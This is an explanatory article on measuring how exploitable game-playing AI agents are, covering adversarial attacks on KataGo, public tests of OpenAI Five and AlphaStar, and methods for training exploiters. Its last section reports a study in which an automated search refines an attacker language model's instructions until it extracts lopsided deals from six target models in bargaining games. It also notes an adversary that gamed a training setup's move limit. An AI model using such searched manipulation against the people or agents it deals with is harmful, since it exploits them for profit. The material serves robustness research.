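The final network beat all the adversaries from the first eight rounds. The ninth-round adversary, which it had never trained against, won 59% of their games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries without using any of the intermediate networks. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, so the defence gave partial protection against them when KataGo searched more. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defences.

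The experiment also showed that choosing between networks by their head-to-head results can favor the more exploitable one. At 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the network from the ninth round. But the original lost 97% of its games to its own adversary, while the newer network lost 59% to its adversary, even though the newer network's adversary had more than three times as much training.

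The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat. The fifth adversary trained for 862 GPU-days, nearly twice as many as the second, but its curriculum never got beyond opponents with 32 visits, while the second had reached 1,024. An evaluator who stopped after one of these failed attacks might have wrongly concluded that the network was secure.

The ninth adversary later beat every one of these networks, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in local minima, where small changes to a mediocre attack no longer improved it. Successful attacks on those networks may also just have taken longer to find.

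A flat training curve for an adversary is weak evidence that its victim has no further weakness. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly became effective against KataGo with search. Starting from a strong player did not prevent flat curves, since an adversary that began as a copy of the 2022 network showed no improvement against that network in 50 million training steps.

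An adversary can also exploit the rules of the training set-up instead of the opponent. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it dragged out many games to the move limit, where it could win on a score that might have changed if play had continued. After they began counting these games as losses for the adversary, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. A heavier penalty eliminated them.

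### A different kind of network

The Go programs with a known cyclic weakness probably all used convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group was safe, which would fail on large loops. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

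*Beyond the Board* estimates that a new transformer-based program reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. The program also won two of three games against professionals. But a cyclic adversary won 78% of its games against the program when the program used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% when the program used 512 visits. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer described the attack on the transformer as another cyclic-group attack.

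This makes it unlikely that convolutional networks alone cause the weakness, although a deeper transformer might behave differently. Adapting the original adversary to attack the transformer program still took substantial compute, at 409 GPU-days compared with 563 to train the program itself.

Tseng and colleagues also tested the transformer program and a convolutional one at different stages of their training. As both programs became stronger, they lost more games to the original adversary. This may be because the adversary had learned to beat a strong program, and weak programs can escape its traps by accident. For example, Wang and colleagues saw an early KataGo network survive some attacks because it played many unnecessary defensive moves.

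### Objections to the KataGo results

Some people argued that the passing attack relied on a technicality in the scoring rules, since KataGo would have won many of those games under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the rules they used, which were at least as common in its training as any other set, and that they had turned off the settings that make it play more like a human. The passing attack is still weak evidence about normal play, especially because a small amount of search prevents it. The objection does not apply to the cyclic attack, in which KataGo loses a large group of stones.

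The attacks rely on querying the program's network while planning moves, which most opponents cannot do. Such access is realistic for KataGo, because anyone can download it, but not for a private program. Pelrine's wins show that people can exploit the weakness without such access once they know about it, but finding it may be much harder. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had used either attack before.

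Although the adversaries needed a lot of compute, neither better general play nor deeper search can explain the original adversary's wins. It loses to beginners, and it used 600 visits against KataGo's 4,096 or more. Three of the later adversaries did search slightly more than their opponents in the matches where KataGo had only 512 visits, but they still won between 13% and 29% of games when they did not search at all.

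People also disagree about whether programs with such weaknesses should be called superhuman. Tseng and colleagues cite a post titled "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs", but they call KataGo superhuman and propose a separate standard, "human-robust". A program fails this standard if an ordinarily skilled person could take over at certain moments and consistently get a much better result. None of the defended programs meets it, because an amateur could stop the cyclic attacks almost every time, for example by capturing the small inner group before the adversary captures the loop.

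KataGo is superhuman if the word describes a program's usual results, but not if it describes results against every opponent. Its rating still predicts games well against people who do not know about the attack, but it would have predicted almost no wins for Pelrine.

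## Matches against people and unfamiliar agents

The Go adversaries trained against one frozen program until they could beat it. Hardly anyone who plays a published agent prepares like that. Many people play the agent once or twice without knowing how it plays, and find any weakness by accident. A result against them is still an average over a pool of opponents, though the pool is larger and more varied. Other people come back, share what they learn and change their play until something works. They are closer to a trained exploiter, although they play far fewer games.

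### OpenAI Five and the public

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base and try to destroy a building called the ancient in the other team's base. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of agents, to play this game, mostly by self-play over ten months. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. Five days later OpenAI opened it to the public for four days, in an event called Arena. OpenAI (2019) wanted to learn how exploitable Five was, and already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot. Five did not learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

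*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%, against 3,193 teams. The human team abandoned 3,140 of the games that Five won, sometimes before play had started. Excluding those games lowers the win rate only slightly, to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117). The 99.4% is a share of games, though it is often described as a share of players defeated, including in the paper itself.

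Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that one of these teams won ten. The remaining 28 teams therefore won 32 games in total, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

The ten wins came in a row, and ONE Esports describes the consistent strategy behind them. The players avoided group fights and attacked buildings along one of the map's three lanes. They cut off the computer-controlled troops that Five needed to damage the players' base. They used invisibility, which Five handled badly, to escape and strike elsewhere, and they bought items that destroy buildings quickly, because Five was slow to defend its ancient. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten straight games about once in 1,000 attempts, so Five was probably the underdog by then, even allowing for this being the best run among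 29 winning teams. Yet removing those ten games would only raise Five's win rate from 99.4% to 99.6%.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said that nobody had found easy exploits like those that work on hand-programmed bots. This is consistent with the ten-game run if he meant easy for an ordinary player. The 115 people who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, and 63% held the game's top rank. Brockman also accepted that the scripted parts of Five, such as the order in which it bought items, were a weakness that more training would not fix.

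The average team played only 2.3 games, which left little time to adapt. GamesBeat reports a 24% win rate for teams with at least one victory, which implies that those 29 teams played about 175 games, or six each. Practice may have helped them win, but winning may also have encouraged them to keep playing, and these totals can't separate the two effects. Players exchanged ideas on Reddit and Discord, so a team could know something about how Five tended to play before its first game.

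Professionals expected to improve with practice. In a blog post about the match with OG, Irpan (2019) reports that the player N0tail was sure his team could win at least one game out of five and would win more often over ten. Nobody tested this prediction. Irpan also guessed that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill, but the winners' high ratings suggest skill mattered a good deal.

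A 99.4% win rate over volunteers therefore shows that most teams who wanted to try Five could not beat it in a couple of games. The rate would probably have been lower if a larger share of the volunteers had been top-ranked teams. It also applies only to a restricted version of the game, which had 17 of the 117 heroes and left out some items. The choice of heroes could matter more than the choice of opponents. In an exhibition in August 2018, an earlier version of Five won two games against a team ranked in the 99.95th percentile. It lost the third, in which the audience had picked Five's heroes to make it lose.

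### AlphaStar's anonymous games

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players choose one of three races with different units, gather resources and build armies. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, with one main agent for each race, and tested it on Battle.net, the game's official online service. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and that the matchmaking system chose its opponents from people who had agreed to take part. Opponents therefore could not prepare for a particular game against it. The team cut short a test of an earlier version because the anonymity broke down after 50 games, and spread the final games over several accounts.

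The final ratings placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. This figure is a rank, whereas Five's 99.4% is a win rate. Because the matchmaking system tries to pair players of similar strength, AlphaStar won only 61 of its 90 final games: 25 of 30 with the Protoss race and 18 of 30 with each of the other two. Vinyals and colleagues say that the test does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. Arena gave people some chance to adapt, while the Battle.net test was designed to prevent this.

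AlphaStar's training method did address exploitation. Its agents learned in a league of almost 900 frozen players, which were saved copies of the learning agents. The main agents played against themselves and past players, the main exploiters trained to beat the main agents, and the league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could counter.

When a main agent played past players, it faced the harder ones more often. If the agent beats a past player with probability $x$, that player's chance of selection is proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With $p = 1$, an opponent that the agent beats 20% of the time appears eight times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues chose this rule because, in a game with as many cycles as StarCraft, maximising the average win rate might produce policies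 that are easy to exploit. An exploiter's strategy is strong but rare, so an agent that trains against all past players equally could ignore it.

A smaller experiment, with one map, one race and no exploiters, compared four ways of choosing training opponents. The Elo ratings come from games against a fixed set of test agents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

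| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Mostly the hardest past versions | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The last two methods are nearly tied in Elo, since a 21-point lead means only slightly better than even odds of winning. But the agent that trained only against its latest version typically lost most of its games to at least one past version, while the agent trained with the mixed method did not. The lowest-rated method's worst result was also much better than that of plain self-play. These past versions had not trained to beat the agent, so even the 71% is weak evidence of how well an opponent trained to exploit it could do.

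In a separate comparison, adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Training against opponents that target weaknesses therefore also improved the average result.

Vinyals and colleagues also reported two trends from the full training run that they read as signs of growing robustness. The main agents improved against a held-out set of agents that followed 17 hand-picked human strategies, such as attacking early with flying units, and the main exploiters became less successful over time. The first trend is good evidence of robustness against the strategies in the set. The second is harder to interpret because each exploiter had limited time to train before it was reset to an agent that imitates human play. As with the failed Go adversaries, later exploiters may have needed more training to find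 weaknesses that were still there.

### When nobody finds a weakness

A public test can miss a rare winning strategy, just as a pool can miss a rare opening. If one team in 2,000 could find the strategy, a test with 90 independent opponents would miss it about 96% of the time, while one with as many teams as Arena would miss it about 20% of the time. Both figures assume that some people can find the strategy. If it requires thousands of practice games or faster reactions than people have, adding more players will not help.

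How long each person plays against the agent may matter as much as how many people play it. The Pokémon players needed repeated games to find their opponent's weaknesses, and people learned the cyclic attack on KataGo only from a trained adversary.

OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate against people also gave no reason to expect that another agent would beat it almost every time. To check their training method, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of Five's computing power. Rerun eventually won more than 98% of its games against the final version of Five. If the two sides of the map are equally strong, Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.48, where a win counts 1, a loss counts 0 and the maximum exploitability is 0.5. Rerun learned by self-play and did not train to beat Five, so it probably won more because of greater general skill than because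 of any particular flaw in Five.

### Opponents that come with the game

Researchers who cannot recruit thousands of people often use a game's built-in opponents. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a widely used benchmark of this kind. As *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) explains, it leaves out the economy and army-building and keeps only the control of individual units in battle. Each agent commands one unit, sees only what is near it, and must work with the other agents to defeat a squad controlled by the game's AI.

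The built-in AI is a very limited opponent here. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), whose *SMAClite* rebuilds the benchmark without the commercial game, explain that SMAC's enemy units have a single standing order, which is to march towards a set location and attack whatever they meet on the way. The order is the same at every difficulty level, so raising the difficulty does not give the agents a new strategy to deal with.

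Training on SMAC amounts to finding an approximate best response to the built-in scripted AI, so the learning agents are the exploiters. A win rate near 100% shows that they coordinated well enough to exploit the script, which is a reasonable test of cooperation, but it gives almost no information about how exploitable the agents themselves are.

Agents could also win on the original benchmark without reacting much to the enemy, because each map had the same units and starting positions every time. *SMACv2* (2022) found that a policy which received only the time step could still win a meaningful share of games on many maps by playing a memorised sequence of actions. SMACv2 makes memorising harder by drawing the teams and starting positions at random, as *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. However, a script still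 controls the enemy, so an agent can do well on SMACv2 without being tested against any other way of fighting.

SMAC-HARD, which Deng and colleagues released in 2024, varies the enemy's strategy by switching at random between several scripts. *MARPO* (2025), which uses SMAC-HARD to test a new training method, says that the limited range of opponents in the original SMAC often leads to overfitting. SMAC-HARD also allows learning agents to control both sides, and experimenters can train agents against some scripts and test them against others. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the mixed scripts were much harder for established methods than the standard opponent, and the trained policies transferred poorly to scripts not used in training.

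*SLICR* (2026) widens the range of opponents further by adding frozen teams trained by reinforcement learning, and it keeps separate lists of enemy strategies for training and testing. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) had already modified SMAC so that both teams could learn at the same time. A held-out script or team is unfamiliar to the agent under test, but it is not an exploiter, because nobody chose it for its results against that agent.

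A perfect score against a built-in opponent can mean little, as a study of Street Fighter II shows. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents to play Ryu against the game's built-in Ryu. They varied the number of frames, at 60 per second, between an agent's decisions. Some agents used a fixed interval, others used a random one, and others learned to choose it. After training, each agent played 100 games against the built-in Ryu and 20 against each of 11 characters it had not faced in training.

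| Frames between decisions | Win rate against Ryu | Average win rate against 11 unseen characters |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 74% | 14% |
| Always 8 | 89% | 11% |
| Always 16 | 100% | 7% |
| Always 60 | 100% | 10% |
| Random, 4 to 8 | 79% | 7% |
| Random, 4 to 16 | 80% | 33% |
| Learned, 4 to 8 | 77% | 22% |
| Learned, 4 to 16 | 83% | 25% |
| Learned, 4 to 16 or 32 | 100% | 22% |

The agent with an interval of 60 frames makes one decision a second, which is far too slow to react to an opponent's attacks, but it still won every game against Ryu. When Nguyen and colleagues examined one of the learned-interval agents more closely, they found that it repeated a few moves almost regardless of what was happening, and the built-in Ryu kept failing to counter them. Most agents won few or no games against the more difficult unseen characters. The agent with the best average against unseen characters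 won only 80% of its games against Ryu, so choosing an agent by its score against Ryu would have missed it.

With 20 games per character, individual results are rough, and repeating the training could change the order. An unfamiliar character also has different moves, so the agents faced a partly new game as well as a new opponent. Each character was beatable, since an agent trained from scratch against it could win every game. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each built-in character may be exploitable in its own way, and recommend that evaluations include other kinds of opponents, such as trained agents.

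### Unfamiliar partners

An agent can also fail with an unfamiliar partner who is trying to help. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, so a partner who lowers the agent's reward also lowers their own. Nobody gains from such a failure, so it is brittleness rather than exploitation.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep left or keep right. Both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they do not. One training run produces an agent that always keeps left, and another produces one that always keeps right. Each agent scores 1 with a copy of itself, but the two score 0 together. Each pair of copies is playing a Nash equilibrium, so neither agent has learned badly. This mismatch cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium policy's guarantee holds against any opponent.

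Hanabi, a cooperative card game, produces the same problem on a larger scale. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few short hints, so good play relies on shared conventions about what a hint means. In *Other-Play* (2020), Hu and colleagues showed that agents trained by self-play can score close to the maximum with copies of themselves but very badly with agents from separate runs of the same training method. The copies share conventions that agents from other runs have not learned. Training agents not to depend on arbitrary conventions improved their results with unfamiliar partners.

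In cooperative games such as Hanabi, a partner who wastes every turn would ruin any agent's score, so the minimum score over all possible partners hardly distinguishes one agent from another. The evaluator has to decide which partners a good agent should cope with. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott and colleagues did this for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They adapted unit tests from software engineering, which check one small piece of behaviour at a time. Each test puts the agent in an unusual situation or gives it a partner who behaves unusually, and checks whether the agent still acts sensibly. They used the tests to compare three proposals for making agents more robust, and found differences that the average reward mostly did not show.

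Many games mix cooperation and competition, such as harvesting a shared resource that runs out if players take too much. *Melting Pot* (2021), by Leibo and colleagues, tests agents in such games by placing them among co-players they did not meet in training. Its more than 80 test scenarios exposed weaknesses that training scores had not shown. A low score in these scenarios can come from brittleness, exploitation or both. An agent that stops harvesting because a newcomer moves in an unfamiliar way is brittle, but it has not been exploited if the newcomer gains nothing. If the newcomer takes what the agent leaves and ends up with more than it would get among other players, it has profited from the agent's weakness, even if it never trained to do so. Recording the co-players' rewards as well as the agent's helps an evaluator tell these cases apart.

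Results with partners show that the coverage problem arises even when no one is looking for weaknesses. They do not give a lower bound on exploitability, because a failure to coordinate with a partner does not show that an opponent could exploit the agent.

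## How to train an opponent that looks for weaknesses

In the public tests of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, each person had only a few games to find a weakness, whereas a learning program can play the same agent millions of times. A fairly standard procedure, known as approximate best response, is to freeze the agent, train several opponents (exploiters) to beat it, keep the strongest and test that one again. Mistakes in several of these steps can make the agent look safer, or more exploitable, than it is.

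### Turning the victim into part of the game

Suppose the exploiter takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the frozen victim takes action $b$ with probability $\pi(b \mid s)$. If the rules of the game lead to state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$, the exploiter faces

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The victim's move probabilities stay the same throughout training, so the victim is another source of chance, like a die. If the victim kept learning, these probabilities would change, and the exploiter's final score would not measure the weakness of any particular agent. The evaluator also has to fix anything else that affects the victim's moves, such as how much it searches. KataGo with 8 search visits was a very different victim from KataGo with 4,096, even though both used the same network.

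Holeček and Lisý chose PPO for the learner. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learns to estimate the value of each action, against an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. They argue that a small network is enough, because a frozen opponent makes the problem stationary.

But a stationary problem can still be hard. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained three slow predators to chase a faster prey around a square. In the harder version, the predators start in one corner and the prey in the opposite one. One of the training methods had difficulty finding a best response in this version even when the prey moved at random. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the starting distance.

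They also analyse a toy game that shows how rewards can be too rare to learn from. Two players play up to $n$ rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the first player gets a point only by winning every round. Any draw or loss ends the game. A player choosing at random wins a round a third of the time, so it first sees a reward after about $3^n$ games on average, or 59,049 for $n = 10$. If it can save each new state it reaches and restart from there, it needs about three tries per round, or 30 in total for $n = 10$.

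An evaluator can make an exploiter's early training easier by starting games from positions close to a win. The Go and Pokémon attacks instead used weaker early opponents and a pre-trained starting network. The exploiter must still finish its training against the real victim, and the test games must begin from the normal starting position, so that the result applies to that victim in the normal game.

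### Why the best exploiter needs a second test

Random choices in training affect how good an exploiter becomes, so evaluators train several from different seeds and keep the best.

However, the best exploiter's score is extreme partly by chance, like the worst pairing's in a large pool. Suppose ten exploiters are all as strong as the victim, so each would win half its games in the long run. The table shows what the highest of their ten scores would be on average.

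| Test games per exploiter | Standard error | Expected score of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 57.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 52.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 50.2% |

With 100 games each, the evaluator would typically report a weakness of almost 8 points that does not exist. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the exploiter on one set of games and measuring it on another. Luck in the first set has no effect on the second, so the new average is an unbiased estimate of this exploiter's win rate. If it wins 620 of 1,000 fresh games, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the true win rate is above 59.5% with 95% confidence. In a symmetric game scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the victim's exploitability is therefore at least 0.095, at the same confidence. More games would bring this figure closer to the exploiter's true margin over 50%, but it would still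 be only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

The bias is negligible if the first test is very large. Holeček and Lisý took the best of ten exploiters per seat, but they tested each over 100,000 games. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, picking the best exploiter inflates their sum over the two seats by at most about 0.01, while the lowest figure they reported in Goofspiel was 0.168.

The same bias arises when an evaluator saves an exploiter at many points in its training and reports only the best score. Dewey and colleagues avoided this by averaging each exploiter's last ten evaluations of 1,000 rounds each. That average can understate the weakness if the exploiter was better earlier in training. Choosing the best saved version and testing it on new games would avoid both problems.

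### A search that infers the hidden cards

PPO and DQN exploiters learn only from the games they play. An evaluator who has the victim's policy can also use it to work out what the victim is probably holding. In Kuhn poker, for example, the cautious agent bets only when it has the king. If an exploiter held the queen and treated the jack and king as equally likely after a bet, it would value calling at (2 − 2)/2 = 0 chips and folding at −1. It would therefore call, and lose 2 chips every time.

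Local best response makes this kind of inference in poker. It assumes that both players will only check or call for the rest of the hand. The method needs no training and runs quickly, but the assumption makes sense only in poker. In the 2022 version of *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues add that the results are notably sensitive to the choice of abstraction and heuristics, which in their view makes the method hard to use broadly.

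Their own algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, replaces the poker rule with a learned network and a deeper search. The name stands for a best response found by information-set Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the exploiter repeats the following steps many times:

1. It draws a complete state of the game, including the hidden cards, from those that fit what it has seen. States that the victim's policy makes more likely come up more often.
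2. It plays forward from that state. It draws the victim's actions from the frozen policy, and picks its own by weighing moves that have done well so far against moves it has hardly tried.
3. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates the result from there, and the search uses this estimate to update the value of the moves that led to it.

The exploiter then makes the move that the search selects. The network trains on the finished games, which makes later searches more accurate.

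Timbers and colleagues first tested this method on small games where they could also calculate the exact NashConv. The exploiters' estimates were between about 86% and 99% of the true value. This is accurate enough to identify a badly exploitable agent but not always to rank two similar ones. For example, if two agents have true NashConvs of 0.50 and 0.45, and the method finds 86% of the first and 99% of the second, the estimates are 0.43 and 0.446, which puts the agents in the wrong order.

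They also compared it with local best response in simplified no-limit poker. The victims had known weaknesses, so the experimenters could calculate what share of the available winnings each method obtained.

| Victim | Local best response | Learned search |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 99% | 69% |
| Acts at random | 65% | 99% |

The assumption built into local best response probably explains much of this. A victim that always calls fits that assumption exactly, so the method's estimates are nearly perfect. A random victim often folds or raises later in the hand, which makes the estimates wrong. The learned search makes no such assumption, but it missed almost a third of the winnings available against the victim that always calls, which is about the simplest opponent possible. An evaluator who ran both methods and kept the better result would have found 99% of the available winnings against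 each victim.

Timbers and colleagues also trained exploiters against several agents based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as chess and Go. These games have no hidden cards to infer, so the search uses the victim's policy only to predict the victim's replies. The small-game figures are a weak guide to accuracy here, because in a large game the exploiter has to find the few sequences of moves that the victim misplays.

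### When no exploiter succeeds

If every exploiter fails, the victim may be robust, or the search may have been too weak, as it was for some of the Go adversaries. An evaluator needs evidence that the search would have found a weakness if one existed.

Running the same training code on a victim whose exploitability is already known tests whether the code works. Holeček and Lisý describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round that involves scissors counts double, which makes a player that chooses evenly among the three moves exploitable. Always playing rock against that player earns nothing against rock, loses 1 to paper and wins 2 from scissors, for an average of 1/3 per round. The sum over both seats, called NashConv, is 2/3, so if the trained exploiter's total is much lower, there is a fault in its code or settings. Phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's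 marks, would be a harder check because games last up to 17 steps, but exact NashConv can still be computed for it.

The evaluator can plant a weakness in a copy of the victim to measure how well the search works on the victim itself, which a test in another game does not show. They make the copy play at random after its opponent makes a particular sequence of moves, then train exploiters against it with the same budget used for the original. With ten legal moves per turn, random play hits a particular four-move sequence once in 10,000 games and a six-move sequence once in a million. If the exploiters find the two-move and four-move sequences but not the six-move one, the evaluator knows roughly how rare a weakness can be before this search misses it.

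Planted weaknesses can be easier to find than natural ones. The cyclic attack on KataGo takes a large part of a game to set up and gives the attacker no benefit until the capture. A search might find every planted weakness that takes only a short sequence of moves to exploit and still have no chance of finding the cyclic attack.

Trying different learners also helps, as the poker comparison shows, provided they differ enough that they are unlikely to miss the same weaknesses. Dewey and colleagues repeated their search with a DQN that had hidden layers four times as large and trained on bigger batches. It did no better, so network size probably wasn't limiting the exploiter. But both exploiters were DQNs, and if DQN explores badly, both could easily have missed the same weaknesses. A tree search or an exploiter that starts from human play would have been a more independent check.

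### Access, starting point and cost

How much an exploiter finds also depends on its access to the victim. The PPO and DQN exploiters only need to play against the victim and see the results. Local best response, ISMCTS-BR and the Go adversaries also need the victim's action probabilities in positions of their choosing. None of these methods has to read the network's weights. To estimate the worst case, developers should give the exploiter all the access they have, including the ability to restart the game from any position. To estimate what outsiders could do to an agent they can only play against, an exploiter with the same restrictions is more realistic, although outsiders may have more time than the evaluator.

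Adapting an exploiter that has beaten an earlier version of the victim can take much less compute than training a new one, as it did in Go. But an adapted exploiter tends to look for the same kind of weakness as before, so at least some exploiters should start from scratch.

A thorough search for weaknesses can take far more samples than training the agent. To plot how the exploitability of their agents fell during training, Chen and colleagues trained agents with three seeds, saved each one at nine points, and trained an exploiter against every saved version. A single curve therefore required 27 exploiters. In the predator-prey game, each exploiter used 200 million samples, while each agent used 40 million. The exploiters for one curve needed 5.4 billion samples in total, 45 times the 120 million used to train the agents. Comparing five training methods this way would take 135 exploiters.

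| Study | Learner | Training per exploiter | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holeček and Lisý | PPO | 3,000 gradient steps | Best of ten per seat |
| Chen and colleagues | MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO | 200 million samples, or 400 million in football | Average over three trained agents |
| Dewey and colleagues | DQN | 1 million steps | Average of the last ten evaluations |

The units differ, and so do the games, so these budgets do not show which search was the most thorough.

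Chen and colleagues found that trained exploiters revealed differences between simulated football agents that direct matches did not. They tested short attacking scenarios, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. Agents trained with their curriculum, which starts games from selected positions, did about as well in direct matches as agents trained with fictitious play or PSRO, but did better against trained exploiters. In the three-against-one scenario, approximate exploitability, summed over both sides, was 0.45 for the curriculum, 0.63 for fictitious play and 0.85 for PSRO. An equilibrium attack shoots from the top, middle and bottom of the pitch equally often, but the fictitious play and PSRO agents had learned to shoot only from the bottom, so a defender that knows this can wait in the right place. The gap between the curriculum and fictitious play is uncertain because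 there were only three seeds and the fictitious play results varied a lot between runs.

### One exploiter at a table of three

Liar's Poker shows what changes with more than two players. Each player holds a private hand of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s". The others can raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the bidder may make one new bid or let the round end. When the round ends, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid was right, and otherwise pays one to each. Dewey and colleagues trained an agent called Solly by self-play on a small version with three digits per hand, each between 1 and 3.

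The two-player results are straightforward to interpret. The table gives Solly's winnings per 100 hands with a stake of $1, and the standard errors.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | +$19 ± 3 |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% | +$9 ± 3 |
| Experienced human players | 100 | 48% | −$4 ± 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | 44% | −$12 ± 3 |

Solly beats both language models but loses to the exploiter by four standard errors. The human result comes from one hundred hands, which are too few to tell whether either side has a small advantage or Solly loses by as much as it does to the exploiter.

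In the three-player version, the exploiter took one seat and frozen copies of Solly took the other two. Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each seat, because the order of play might affect how easily Solly could be exploited, but found no material difference. The exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round against a version of Solly with very little training, and about 0.25 against later versions. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.

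Three copies of Solly would each average 0 over the three seats, so 0.25 is roughly what one player gains by switching to the exploiter's policy. This is an estimate of one player's term in NashConv, not of the most Solly could lose. The two remaining copies of Solly lose about 0.125 each, and the exploiter has nobody to cooperate with. Two opponents who worked together against a single Solly might win much more from it.

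To estimate how much a frozen agent could lose to colluding opponents, an evaluator could train two exploiters as a team. Everything the team wins comes from the frozen agent, so the game has two sides with opposite interests. If real opponents couldn't collude, a single exploiter gives a more relevant measure.

### Collecting many different failures

A trained exploiter usually settles on one way of winning. That is enough to prove a weakness, but a developer repairing the agent would also want to know about other weaknesses. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduces MADRID, a method that searches for many failures at once. The paper tests the method on TiZero, an agent that learned full 11-against-11 simulated football using self-play and a hand-designed curriculum.

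MADRID changes the situation in which play begins instead of training a new opponent. It divides the pitch into a grid by ball position and, for each cell, stores the situation in which TiZero has shown the highest regret so far. Regret is how much worse the agent does than it could have done. Nobody knows the best possible play, so MADRID estimates regret by comparing TiZero with several reference policies, and it keeps a separate grid for each. It then varies the stored situations and replaces one whenever a variation shows higher regret. This is a form of quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods that look for many good solutions that differ from each other. The diversity is useful because a search for the single worst situation might return many versions of the same mistake.

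The search found several previously unnoticed weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a later account of the work, lists ineffective finishing and misunderstandings of the offside rule among them. Some would worsen TiZero's goal difference against any competent team, while others might matter only against an opponent that deliberately exploited them.

A high regret shows that TiZero plays a situation badly, since a reference policy did better there, but TiZero's exploitability in a full match also depends on whether an opponent can bring that situation about. An evaluator could test this by training an exploiter from the stored situations and gradually moving its starting point back to the kick-off. The grid keeps the largest of many noisy measurements in each cell, so each stored failure needs to be replayed before anyone relies on it, just as the best of ten exploiters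 needs to be retested.

### Opponents that look for profit

The procedure also works when the victim is a language model and the exploiter is a prompt. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four simple economic games. The attacker was always GPT-5.2 with instructions to maximise its own payoff. A search program wrote up to 12 variations of these instructions in each of five rounds and kept the four that earned the most. It used no list of known attacks and no judge to label messages as deceptive. The attacker then played 20 new episodes with the winning instructions, which removed the bias from selecting the instructions that had scored best.

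In the bargaining game, the two sides divide 100 units and each has costs of 30, so an agreement leaves a surplus of 40 to share. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The table shows the average surplus per episode.

| Target | Attacker, before search | Attacker, after search | Target, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
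| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |

Before the search, all six targets got roughly an even split, and their scores did not distinguish them. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-best result before the search and the worst after it. This game isn't zero-sum, because an agreement creates value, so the measure of a target's weakness is its own result, not the attacker's profit alone. Any target can guarantee itself 0 by refusing every offer, but all six averaged less than that after the search.

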